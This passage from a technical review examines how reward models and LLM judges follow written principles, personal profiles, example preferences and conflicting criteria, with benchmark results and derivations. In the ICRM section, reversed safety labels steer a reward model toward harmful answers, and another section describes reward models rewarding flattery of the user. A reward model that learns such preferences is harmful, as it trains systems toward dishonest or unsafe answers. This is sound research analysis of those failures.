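| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time (judge) | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| Same order for every reader | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Random order | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

The best reward model and the best judge are almost equal in accuracy, but the judge gave the same ranking under all three wordings of the prompt only 16.3% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of producing a whole ranking at once, which can make small changes in the prompt matter more. A larger judge didn't help much either, as Qwen3-235B beat the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by only three points on pairs. Both of the large judges date from 2025, so newer, stronger models may do better.

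The Skywork model chose correctly on 70.0% of pairs, which implies, under the mixture model from the reversal test, that it took the reader's situation into account about 40% of the time. It picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time, which implies only 32%. One likely reason is that the situation often moved the right answer up the ranking without bringing it to the top. That doesn't help a developer who uses a reward model to choose among several answers and keeps only the top one.

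Some of the low scores probably have little to do with preferences. A judge that scores one answer at a time gives a whole number from 1 to 10, so it can give both answers in a pair the same score, which Zhou and Li count as an error. This would explain why Llama-3.1-8B got only 30.0% of the pairs right with this method. If it did no better than chance on the pairs it scored differently, it must have tied on about 40% of all pairs. The yes-or-no judges had another disadvantage, since their instructions covered relevance and factual accuracy but not how well an answer suited the reader.

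The Skywork model did worst on mathematics and code, where it judged 65.9% of pairs correctly, compared with about 73% for chat and for questions that sound dangerous. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. The judges that scored one answer at a time did worst on writing, where answers average 1,454 tokens (words or parts of words).

The labels also limit what we can conclude from RMGAP. Two language models checked the answers and prompts, GPT-5.1 settled disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the instances. But they didn't ask any lawyers or workshop leaders which answer they would want, and they don't report how well people do on the test. A few of the answers labelled wrong might suit the reader just as well. None of the 24 set-ups included a model trained on written principles, so RMGAP mainly shows how much of a reader's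 situation ordinary reward models and judges already pick up.

### Finding the relevant preference in a long profile

Ghate and colleagues stated the preferences explicitly but mixed the important ones with others. They chose 18 real respondents with varied views from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, political and religious attitudes. They turned each respondent's answers into a profile of about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life". They then combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to create 288 simulated users.

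They then matched 24 survey questions to prompts from PRISM, such as "Should I believe in God?" For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two replies that reflect opposite answers to the survey question, without mentioning the survey. It then rewrote each reply in contrasting styles, such as long and short. Three annotators checked 200 replies and found nearly all acceptable.

The replies form six pairs for each user, prompt and type of style, for a total of 165,888 comparisons. In four of these pairs, the replies take different stances, and the one closer to the user's values should win. In the other two, the replies take the same stance, and the one in the user's preferred style should win.

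The researchers tested four judges and two trained reward models under 11 conditions. One condition gave no information about the user. The others gave the user's values, styles or both, with or without step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt contained both, the researchers told the model to put values first, told it to put styles first, or gave no instruction about priority.

With the full profile, the best model's accuracy was below 75%. When the input contained only the preferences relevant to the conversation, accuracy was above 99%. The gap suggests that the main difficulty was finding the relevant preference, not applying it.

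However, the 99% is partly a result of how Ghate and colleagues chose the data. They kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, given the relevant preferences alone, picked the right reply every time. This makes the fall easier to interpret, because the remaining pairs are easy to judge with the right statement, but the study can't show how hard it is to apply a personal preference in general. GPT-4.1 wasn't one of the six models, and none of the 11 conditions gave a model only the relevant preferences, so a weaker model might have made some of its errors even with a perfect profile.

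A scorer can get many of the six pairs right without using the whole profile. One that followed the styles perfectly but ignored the values would get both style pairs and half of the other four right, or 67%. One that followed the values perfectly but ignored style would get all four value pairs and half of the other two right, or 83%. Both figures assume that values come first when the two conflict. The best model scored between these figures, below 75%. The better of the two trained reward models, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, reached only about 63% even in the groups of users where it did best.

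A scorer may therefore rely on the four style statements, which apply to almost every reply, and make little use of the 200 value statements, of which perhaps one or two matter for a given question. When a value and a style conflicted and the prompt set no priority, all six models favored the style, even when the profile had only four statements of each kind.

When the prompt included values, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by five to six points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by two to four. It did little when the prompt included only styles, possibly because reasoning helps a judge search the profile and four style statements need no searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve. Gemini may not have improved because Ghate and colleagues had turned off its built-in reasoning and limited the length of its output.

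GPT-4.1 mini's written reasoning shows that the search can be messy. One user says that God is not important in his life but wants children to learn religious faith. When asked which reply to "Should I believe in God?" he would prefer, the judge first picked the one that affirmed faith. It chose the secular one only when it reasoned step by step. In a case about abortion, the judge reviewed the user's views on religion, family, immigration and government surveillance and reached the right answer. It never cited a view on abortion itself, although the profile was supposed to include all of the user's survey answers. It seems to have guessed from related opinions, which would fail for a religious user with liberal views on abortion.

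The models' general preferences matter less here than they did for reversed principles. Without a profile, all six leaned towards secular views, and most favored long replies. But their accuracy was only one or two points higher for secular users than for traditional ones, whereas they lost 25 points when given the full profile.

These results suggest splitting the task between two models. One would pick the statements that bear on the question, and the other would score the answers using only those. If the scorer is right 99% of the time with the correct statement and 50% without it, the first model would need to find the correct statement in only about half of cases for the pair to match 75%. Ghate and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and real profiles may be harder to search, since people's preferences don't come as neatly separated survey answers.

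### Inferring the preference from examples

Some people can't describe their taste but can easily say which of two answers they like better. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model called ICRM (in-context reward modeling) that works from such choices. Its input contains a set of example pairs, each with a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, followed by the new answer to score, with no written instruction.

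Instead of a single Bradley-Terry probability that answer A beats answer B, ICRM estimates a range of plausible values, given the examples. It describes the range with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. For each answer, the model outputs a utility score and a confidence score, s. The two utilities give the usual Bradley-Terry probability, μ, and the two confidence scores give τ, which expresses how sure the model is of μ:

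τ = ln(1 + exp(s_A)) + ln(1 + exp(s_B)) + 1

Probability that A wins ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

If μ is 0.82 and τ is 5, the model's certainty is about equivalent to a record of 4.1 wins and 0.9 losses for A, and the standard deviation is 0.16. If τ is 50, the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

During training, the loss has two parts. One rewards the model for giving the labelled winner a high probability. The other penalizes it for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely, and this penalty shrinks as the number of examples N grows. Hong and colleagues prove that the lowest loss for a single comparison occurs at

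μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.1 for their main tests. With one example, the model should therefore aim for a probability of 0.92 for the labelled winner, and with 16 examples for 0.994. It never gains by claiming complete certainty. The weights don't change when a user supplies examples. The network has learned to turn any set of examples into an estimate in a single pass, so this is an approximation to Bayesian inference and not an exact calculation for each user.

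The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on an existing collection of preference pairs, with 1 to 16 examples in each input, then tested ICRM with up to 64. The table shows its average accuracy on RM-Bench and that of two ordinary reward models given the same examples.

| Scorer | No examples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM | not reported | 60.5 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
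| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 70.2 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| GRM (ordinary reward model) | 68.2 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.9 |

On RM-Bench, ICRM improves by about 10 points as it sees more examples, while the ordinary models get slightly worse. But with 64 examples, ICRM is only 0.6 points better than the Bradley-Terry model with none, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RM-Bench mostly rewards correct and safe answers, which ordinary reward models already favor, so the gain shows that ICRM can learn from examples but doesn't show whether it can learn one person's unusual preferences.

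Reversing the labels gives better evidence. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in two sets of safety and helpfulness comparisons, so that the examples favored the more harmful or dishonest answer. ICRM followed the reversed preference more often as the number of examples grew, up to 89% of the time. *Using Context Is Not Enough* found that its personalized reward models largely ignored swapped labels. The two results aren't directly comparable, because ICRM's examples all point in the same broad direction, while one person's past choices can reflect many tastes. Still, the ICRM results show that a reward model can learn from the labels in its examples and not just from their topics. It can also learn harmful preferences this way, and Hong and colleagues recommend limiting who can supply the examples.

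They also tested whether ICRM could follow a preference by degrees. They reversed a fraction r of the examples from a safety dataset, from none to all in steps of 10%, and measured how often ICRM chose the reversed answer on moral dilemmas written by people. Ideally this rate would equal r. The average gap was 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for Qwen3-4B used as a judge, so the preference carried over from safety questions to moral dilemmas. In a separate comparison on safety data with 32 examples, the gap was 26 points for a Bradley-Terry model trained to read examples and 10 points for ICRM. Without the penalty towards the uniform distribution, ICRM did about as badly as the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the benefit came from the penalty.

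Matching a fraction makes sense for a group of people who disagree, but less so for one person. If the baker likes short answers about baking and long ones about taxes, half of his choices favor short answers. A model that predicted 50% for every question would match that fraction but be of no use to him. A useful model would need to learn when each preference applies. This is the same selection problem as in the long profiles, and Hong and colleagues didn't test for it.

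ICRM also supplied the reward for training a small Qwen model in mathematics, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as its examples. The trained model solved 53.8% of 500 problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. Because correctness in mathematics isn't a matter of taste, this shows only that ICRM's scores are usable in training.

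### Written principles or examples?

Hong and colleagues argue that people's preferences often mix several qualities that are hard to list in advance, which is a good reason to use examples. Someone choosing between two condolence notes may know at once which sounds right but be unable to say why. A written principle such as "be warm but not sentimental" would leave out much of what they noticed.

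Examples are also ambiguous. If the baker picks the shorter answer three times, and each time it is also the one with less jargon and no headings, his choices fit three principles. The sentence "I don't mind long answers, but I hate headings" settles the question. He can also reread and correct that sentence later, whereas ICRM doesn't describe what it inferred. Its confidence score might show that it is uncertain, but not between which explanations.

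Examples also take up much more room than a written preference, which usually needs fewer than 50 tokens. One example built from a typical RMGAP writing task, with its prompt and two answers, would take about 3,100 tokens, so only five would fit within the 16,384-token limit on ICRM's training inputs. For long answers, a user might run out of room before supplying the dozens of examples with which ICRM did best.

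Neither ICRM's tests nor EVALUESTEER compares written descriptions with example choices from the same people. A comparison would need to collect both from each person, then check which better predicts their later choices. The examples would probably have the largest advantage on tastes that people find hard to describe, and the smallest on simple ones such as length.

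## What happens when several principles conflict?

The retired baker may want short answers but also want every step explained. This conflict matters less if the reward model applies one principle at a time, because it can correctly prefer a short reply under one principle and a detailed reply under the other. If the developer puts both principles into one input and asks for a single winner, the model has to decide which principle counts for more. The same problem arose with the long profiles whenever a user's values and style preferences favored different replies.

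### Weighted sums and priority orders

In this invented example, a scorer rates two answers to "Why does bread rise?" from 1 to 5 on accuracy and on brevity. The short answer simplifies a little and gets 4 for accuracy and 5 for brevity. The long answer gets 5 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. The winner depends on how the scorer combines the ratings.

| Way of combining the ratings | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
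|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 60% accuracy and 40% brevity | 4.4 | 3.4 | Short |
| Weighted sum, 90% accuracy and 10% brevity | 4.1 | 4.6 | Long |
| Strict priority, accuracy first | 4 | 5 | Long |
| Strict priority, brevity first | 5 | 1 | Short |

A weighted sum lets a large gain in brevity make up for a small loss of accuracy, while a strict priority order uses brevity only to break ties in accuracy. With whole-number ratings, any accuracy weight above 80% gives the same winners as the strict order, since the smallest possible gap in accuracy is 1 and the largest in brevity is 4. With fractional ratings, no fixed weight guarantees this. For example, an accuracy gap of 0.1 would need a weight of about 98% to outweigh a brevity gap of 4.

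"Accuracy matters more than brevity" could mean that accuracy gets 60% of the weight, or that brevity only breaks ties in accuracy. The two readings can lead to different winners. The second is also more sensitive to small scoring errors. If noise gives two equally accurate answers accuracy scores of 4.1 and 4.0, the first wins even if it is ten times as long.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies its criteria in a strict order. To label pairs of answers to legal questions, the researchers check whether each answer attempts the question, then whether it is faithful to the supplied text, then whether it is correct, then whether it is complete. The first criterion on which the answers differ decides the winner. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the only criterion is whether the model declines to give one. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner,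 and the researchers discarded the ties.

### Judging by one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LLM judges that can read images change their verdicts when the criterion changes. It has 425 prompts, each with an image and two answers: 299 open-ended tasks, such as captions, and 126 reasoning problems with checkable answers. Each type has five criteria, including completeness, factual accuracy and expressiveness for open-ended tasks, and logic, exploration of alternatives and conciseness for reasoning problems.

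Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the answers on one criterion at a time, with three students per item. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning. The researchers kept 1,425 labels. In 315 of the prompts, the answer that wins on one criterion loses on at least one other, which gives 782 conflicting pairs of criteria.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They mostly chose answers of similar length and removed reasoning problems where only one answer was correct. They also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about which answer was better overall. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on ordinary pairs.

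Xiong and colleagues use three metrics:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the right winner under every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the judge gives different winners for at least one conflicting pair of criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both winners right.

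A judge that ignored the criterion would score zero on trade-off sensitivity and conflict matching, while one that guessed at random would match about 25% of the conflicts. The table gives each judge's average accuracy on single criteria and its conflict matching rate, both in percent.

| Judge | Open-ended, single criterion | Open-ended, both sides of a conflict | Reasoning, single criterion | Reasoning, both sides of a conflict |
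|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 43.1 | 80.9 | 65.8 |
| o3 | 69.2 | 42.7 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 44.9 | 69.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 38.5 | 77.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 17.3 | 55.3 | 25.6 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 8.4 | 59.5 | 13.2 |

Even o4-mini, which had the highest pluralistic accuracy, got every criterion right on only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning prompts.

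A conflicting pair of criteria works as a reversal test with human labels. q subtracts the pairs judged wrongly under both principles from those judged correctly under both, so it can't exceed the conflict matching rate. o4-mini's q is therefore at most 0.43 on open-ended tasks and 0.66 on reasoning. GPT-4.1 reached 0.83 on Jia and colleagues' criteria, but the images and the deliberately difficult pairs probably explain some of the difference.

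If o4-mini is as accurate on conflicting criteria as it is on average, we estimate that it picked the same answer under both criteria in about 53% of the open-ended conflicts and got both wrong in about 4%. If its errors on the two criteria were independent, these figures would be about 42% and 9%. The difference is consistent with a judge that often prefers the same answer whichever criterion it is given. On the reasoning problems, its results are close to what independent errors would produce. Criteria such as conciseness may be easier to apply there because the judge can check them by looking at the answer.

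Xiong and colleagues don't report separately how judges do when the criteria agree, but their figures allow a rough comparison for UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained on overall preferences. It got every criterion right on 54 of the 299 open-ended prompts. On the 206 prompts with a conflict, getting every criterion right requires choosing different winners for the conflicting criteria, which the model did only 34 times. At least 20 of its 54 successes must therefore come from the 93 prompts without a conflict. Its success rate was at least 22% without a conflict and at most 17% with one. The real gap could be much larger, although prompts without a conflict may also have fewer criteria to get right.

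The researchers also listed all the criteria in one prompt and asked for a separate verdict on each. This saves computation, but GPT-4o's conflict matching rate fell from 44.9% to 26.4% on open-ended tasks and from 55.2% to 34.5% on reasoning. On reasoning, o4-mini's rate fell by 10 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 12. GPT-5's rate, however, rose by about five points on both kinds of task.

When a model judges several criteria in one pass, it can apply one criterion while judging another. In one example, a user asks for the age of a man in a picture, as a single decade, and a description of his hair. One answer gives a single decade but mentions period clothing that isn't in the picture. The other sticks to what is visible but gives the age as "late 30s to early 40s". When o4-mini judged each criterion separately, it preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy.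 When it judged both criteria in one pass, it preferred the first answer on both, and under factual accuracy it faulted the second for not giving a single decade.

### Stating the priority in the principle

Yu and colleagues tested whether the way a principle is written affects RewardAnything-8B's choices. They used the "hard" part of RM-Bench, where a correct, concise answer is often paired with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. The table lists their five priority goals and which answer in such a pair should win under each.

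| Goal | What the principle asks for | Winner it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Long answers, ignoring accuracy | Wrong, long answer |
| Length above accuracy | Accuracy counts only if the lengths are similar | Wrong, long answer |
| Length equal to accuracy | Both count equally | Unclear |
| Accuracy above length | Length counts only if the answers are equally correct | Correct, short answer |
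| Accuracy only | Correct answers, ignoring length | Correct, short answer |

RewardAnything-8B scored 82.5% under the principle "accuracy only" and 81.6% under "accuracy above length". Its score was notably lower when length and accuracy counted equally. Yu and colleagues conclude that users should state which goal comes first, because a model without a clear priority may fall back on the same biases as an ordinary reward model.

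RM-Bench's labels always mark the correct answer as the winner, regardless of the principle. A scorer that perfectly followed "length only" would get close to 0% on these pairs, while one that ignored the principle and preferred correct answers would do well. The experiment measures agreement with fixed correctness labels, so it can't show whether a model follows an arbitrary order of priorities. Testing that would require relabeling the pairs so that the long answer wins whenever length comes first.

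Another problem is that the "equal" principle ends with "Worst responses are short and concise", which could lead the scorer to reject the correct answer in a hard pair. The lower accuracy may therefore come from following that sentence rather than from difficulty weighing two equal goals.

Yu and colleagues also compared principles at three levels of clarity. The vaguest stated only that good responses are preferred. The second listed two objectives, accuracy and detail. The third ranked correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and specified that a correct, concise answer is always better than an incorrect, detailed one. The ranked version worked best, and the list of objectives sometimes did worse than the vague principle. This is likely because accuracy and detail favor different answers on hard pairs, so naming both without ranking them creates a conflict.

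The advice to rank the goals and give rules for applying them is sensible, but the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The extra rule in the best principle describes exactly the choice that the hard pairs present and specifies which side the scorer should prefer. A fairer test of clarity would use rules written without looking at how the benchmark pairs its answers.

In the main RM-Bench comparison, the principle ranked accuracy above style and length. RewardAnything-8B got 84.4% of the hard pairs right, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 69.5% for GPT-4.1, which both received the principle as a system prompt. This is good evidence that RewardAnything-8B can prioritize accuracy when a wrong answer looks more impressive, but not that it could prioritize length if told to.

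### When the principles don't settle the winner

Sometimes the stated principles don't determine which answer should win, however carefully a scorer applies them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a question about how to get to campus. Answer A meets two of the four criteria by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost. Answer B meets the other two by picking one option and using no more than 12 words. The rubric allows weights of 0.35 on each of A's criteria and 0.15 on each of B's, in which case A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. It also allows the reverse, in which case B wins by the same margin.

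Pan and colleagues propose that a scorer should name a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. If w is the set of weights and x lists A's score minus B's on each criterion, A wins only when the smallest possible value of w·x is above zero, and B only when the largest is below zero. Otherwise the scorer should leave the pair undecided, or name a winner and state the extra assumption it made. If the rubric only rules out zero weights, an answer must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none to win.

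Most reward models can't do either of these things. A pointwise model nearly always scores one answer higher, and a pairwise model trained to name a winner has to pick one, so both imply a trade-off between the principles even if nobody stated one. An unstated trade-off comes from the model's general preference, and a reader can't tell from the score whether the principles or this preference decided it.

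Pan and colleagues tested whether judges leave such pairs undecided when told to. Their TradeoffBench includes 1,345 pairs with a conflict among five yes-or-no criteria. In one version, the judge sees only a list of which answer won on each criterion, not the answers themselves, and a rule to leave conflicts undecided and not to count which answer won more criteria. Six open models, run without reasoning, handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but named a winner on 9% to 81% of the conflicts. When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, many verdicts changed with the position. In all 577 cases where a model stuck with the same answer, that answer had won more criteria.

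These models had no text to read, so they couldn't have preferred one answer's style or content. They seem to count every criterion equally by default. Jia and colleagues assumed the same rule when labeling their set with replaced criteria, where the judges lost accuracy. In a separate test of all possible combinations of criteria, models using reasoning named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, so current models can follow the rule.

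Even a strong judge often names a winner when it has no rule for settling conflicts between principles. GPT-6.1-sol, the frontier model in the study, read the actual answers and named no winner in any of 400 judgments on conflicting pairs when it had the rule. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 of them. It reported the conflict in all 176 cases, but in 119 it didn't say what assumption it had used to settle it. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

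A judge may also fail to notice a conflict. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of answers on which four people all agreed which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was less harmful, and these criteria didn't all favor the same answer. They presented each pair in both orders. GPT-6.1-sol had the rule but still named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid judgments. In all 16, its own ratings showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to ratings that differed from the people's. A better rule for combining criteria wouldn't fix these errors.

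Setting rough priorities among the principles helps a little. In a set of human comparisons judged on four criteria, the researchers let each criterion's weight range from 20% to 40%, so any three criteria outweigh the fourth. This decided another 756 of 30,425 comparisons. The verdicts disagreed with the person's overall choice in 3.9% of these new cases, compared with 0.9% of cases where no criterion favored the losing answer.

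Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *JudgeProfile* that judges have consistent priorities of their own. They asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and detail, and estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. After they excluded two judges with severe position bias, judges who disagreed about the overall winner still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, in a pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges found one plan more specific, and all 18 with consistent verdicts on insight found the other more insightful, but the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which plan was better overall.

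Each judge's estimated weights for the criteria were highly repeatable when the researchers split its data in two (a reliability of at least 0.91), but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Two judges given the same criteria without priorities may therefore each settle conflicts consistently but in different ways. Priorities don't explain all the disagreement, since judges who chose different winners agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time.

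### Reversing only the priority order

The clearest test would have a scorer compare the same two answers twice under the same principles, changing only which principle comes first. As of October 2026, there seems to be no such published test for reward models or LLM judges. The closest work either studies models that write answers or keeps the order of the principles fixed.

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) kept the user's request the same and reversed only the priority clause in the system prompt, for example from privacy above autonomy to autonomy above privacy. A judge model then rated how well the answer preserved each value. Their main aim was to predict from a model's internal activations which value would win, but one of their baselines used only the order stated in the prompt. For three pairs of values in small Qwen models, this baseline could partly predict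 whether the answer would break that order, with a score of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the models broke one order more often than its reverse, as they would if they had a default priority that the prompt only partly changed.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests judges on answers to conflicting instructions, where the system prompt should take priority over the user's request. Judges often preferred the answer that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. Most did significantly worse than random guessing, which suggests a consistent preference for the wrong side. Because the system prompt always has priority in these cases, the results can't show whether judges would do better if the user's request had priority.

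A reversal test would also have to separate the priority of the principles from the order in which the prompt lists them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a prompt asks a judge to score several criteria at once, changing their order can shift the scores. If a developer always listed the most important principle first, a judge that gave more weight to the top of the list would appear to follow the priority. For two principles, a test would need four versions of each pair, with each priority order stated under both listing orders.

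## Why do models fall back on a general preference?

When a principle reverses the usual preference, expresses one person's taste, or conflicts with another principle, scorers often give the same ranking they would have given without a principle. The cause may be the training pairs, preferences the underlying language model had before it was trained as a scorer, or the way a scorer combines separate observations into a verdict. More than one of these explanations could be true, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

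### Training pairs that make the principle redundant

Suppose that in a share s of the training pairs, the answer that wins under the principle is also the better answer in general. A model that ignores the principle and learns only general quality gets those pairs right and the others wrong, so its error rate is 1 − s. That is 10% when s is 0.9 and 50%, no better than chance, when s is 0.5.

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss rather than the error rate. If the generally better answer is the preferred one in a share s of training pairs, a model that knows only general quality does best by giving that answer a probability of s. Its average loss is then −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is 0.69 when s is 0.5 and 0.33 when s is 0.9. Learning to follow the principle can bring the loss close to zero in both cases, so it reduces the loss by about half as much when s is 0.9.

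The gradient on the principle's weight shrinks faster than the loss as the principle and general quality agree on more pairs. Suppose they agree on a share s of pairs, and that a model's score difference is the sum of a general-quality term and a term that depends on the principle. If the model has so far fitted only general quality, it gives the winner a probability of s on agreeing pairs and 1 − s on conflicting pairs. Each agreeing pair then contributes a gradient of 1 − s towards a higher weight on the principle, and each conflicting pair contributes s. Weighted by their shares of the data, the two groups contribute s(1 − s) each, for a total of 2s(1 − s).

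| Share of pairs where the principle is redundant (s) | Errors from ignoring the principle | Lowest loss without the principle | Pull towards the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The pull reaches zero only when s is 1, so with clean labels and enough training, a model should still learn to use the principle, only more slowly. Label errors make this harder. Among 1,000 pairs with s = 0.9 and wrong labels on 5% of them, 140 labels go against general quality. Only 95 of these follow the principle, and the other 45 are mistakes. With s = 0.5 and the same error rate, 475 of the 500 labels that go against general quality follow the principle.

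Real training data can be about this redundant. On Preference Bench, which comes from the same source as Prometheus-2's training data, Pitis and colleagues found that two ordinary reward models chose the labelled winner 88.8% and 89.4% of the time without seeing the criterion, which suggests that s is about 0.9. They then replaced the criteria with the request for bad answers that they had also used on Chatbot Arena. By the same estimate as for the Arena votes, Prometheus-2 reversed about 27% of its verdicts, compared with 49% for Mistral RM and 54% for UltraRM, neither of which was trained on stated criteria. When a criterion asked for random ratings, Prometheus-2 still agreed with the original labels 87.6% of the time.

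This fits the redundancy argument, but the three models differ in many other ways, and on the Arena votes Prometheus-2 and Mistral RM did about equally well. Mistral RM and Mistral CARM are easier to compare because they differ only in CARM's further training, mostly on reversals. That training raised the estimated share of reversed verdicts on Preference Bench from 49% to 75%.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Jia and colleagues trained their models on every comparison twice with opposite winners, so s was exactly 0.5. The smallest model still stayed close to chance, probably because it was too small for the task. Large LLM judges also fall back on their general preference, although nobody trained them specifically to score by principles. Their training data may contain similar redundancy, but the published experiments don't show this.

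### Features that stop tracking quality

General quality is a feature that predicts the label in training but may not do so later. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya et al., 2024) analyses scorers that rely on such "spurious" features. In its example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A scorer trained on data where better answers often contained lists gives a high score to a shallow bulleted outline.

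Their analysis treats the true reward R as a random quantity that varies across prompts and answers. A scorer predicts it as a weighted sum of n features plus a constant, and they measure the mean squared error. A feature is relevant if its covariance with R is at least some fixed amount, and spurious if its covariance is close to zero. For a scorer with a single feature c, the best weight is Cov(c, R) / Var(c), and the error is

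Error = Var(R) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the reward. A spurious feature has a ρ of about zero, so the scorer predicts the average reward for every answer and its error equals the full variance of R.

Their first theorem is that a scorer with n relevant features always has a smaller error than one whose n features include k spurious ones. For example, if the features are uncorrelated with each other and each relevant one has a correlation of 0.4 with the reward, five relevant features leave 20% of the reward's variance unexplained (1 − 5 × 0.4²). Replacing two of them with spurious features raises that to 52%.

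The theorem is too strong as stated. Its assumptions only set a minimum relevance for each feature, so a single very good feature can predict better than several weak ones. A scorer with one feature at ρ = 0.9 and one spurious feature leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, while a scorer with two independent relevant features at ρ = 0.3 leaves 82%. The theorem needs another condition, such as requiring the relevant features to be equally informative.

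A second, more important limitation here is that Gupta and colleagues fit the weights on the same distribution of prompts and answers that they use to measure the error. A spurious feature then gets a weight near zero, and its only harm is taking a place that a better feature could have filled. So they don't explain why a scorer would put a large weight on such a feature.

The weight on the general preference that works best in training can cause large errors under a new principle. Suppose the general preference and the label are each coded as +1 or −1 for every pair. If s is 0.9, their correlation in training is 0.8, so the best weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.36 of the variance. If the model keeps that weight under a principle unrelated to general quality, the error rises to 1.64, which is worse than the 1.00 it would get by always predicting the average. If the principle reverses every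 pair, the error is 3.24.

The second theorem states that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some reward that no weighted sum of them can predict at all. After subtracting their averages, n criteria span at most n dimensions in a much larger space of possible rewards, so one can always choose a reward at right angles to all of them. A scorer that only reweights accuracy, clarity and length therefore can't follow every principle someone might write. But the theorem proves only that a missed reward exists, not that anyone would want it, and a large neural network is not a weighted sum of a short list. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how such scorers fail, not as a refutation of them in practice.

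One proposed remedy is to have a language model write criteria for each prompt before it scores the answers, which is meant to keep the scoring focused on what matters. The results are positive overall but uneven. On comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.5% with a standard judging prompt to 93.3%. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.0%.

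### Preferences that come from pretraining

When several rules fit the training labels, something other than the labels must determine which one a model learns. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, suggested that text from the internet plays a large part. They fine-tuned reward models from LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction, then tested them on data that differed from the training data in 69 ways.

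Some differences between the training and test data were large, such as a change from English to Spanish or from arithmetic to university mathematics. Others tested whether the model had learned a specific wrong rule, such as rewarding answers that flatter the user. To separate preference from ability, the researchers counted only the examples that the model could classify correctly after training on the target data. On average, the reward models got 85% of these right when the difference was large, but about 53%, close to chance, on the tests for wrong rules. For example, models trained on ordinary requests, such as a grocery list for a healthy meal, did poorly on questions about common misconceptions.

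Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models don't learn to evaluate instruction-following by default and instead favour personas that resemble internet text. The models would have generalized better overall if they had scored each answer by how likely it was as text. Larger models did better when the training and test data differed greatly, but not on tests of whether they had learned the wrong rule. Techniques based on a model's internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to separate instruction-following from behaviours that resemble it. The researchers collected the 15 hardest tests into a benchmark called GENIES.

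The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models belong to the first LLaMA generation. It also used only one criterion, whether the answer followed the instruction. Its result suggests why a model might settle on some general preference, but it is not direct evidence of what happens when a written principle requires something else.

Pitis and colleagues later tested Llama 3 both as a base model, which had only been pretrained, and as an Instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how often each chose the right winner under a reasonable criterion, and the estimated share of verdicts it reversed when asked to prefer bad answers.

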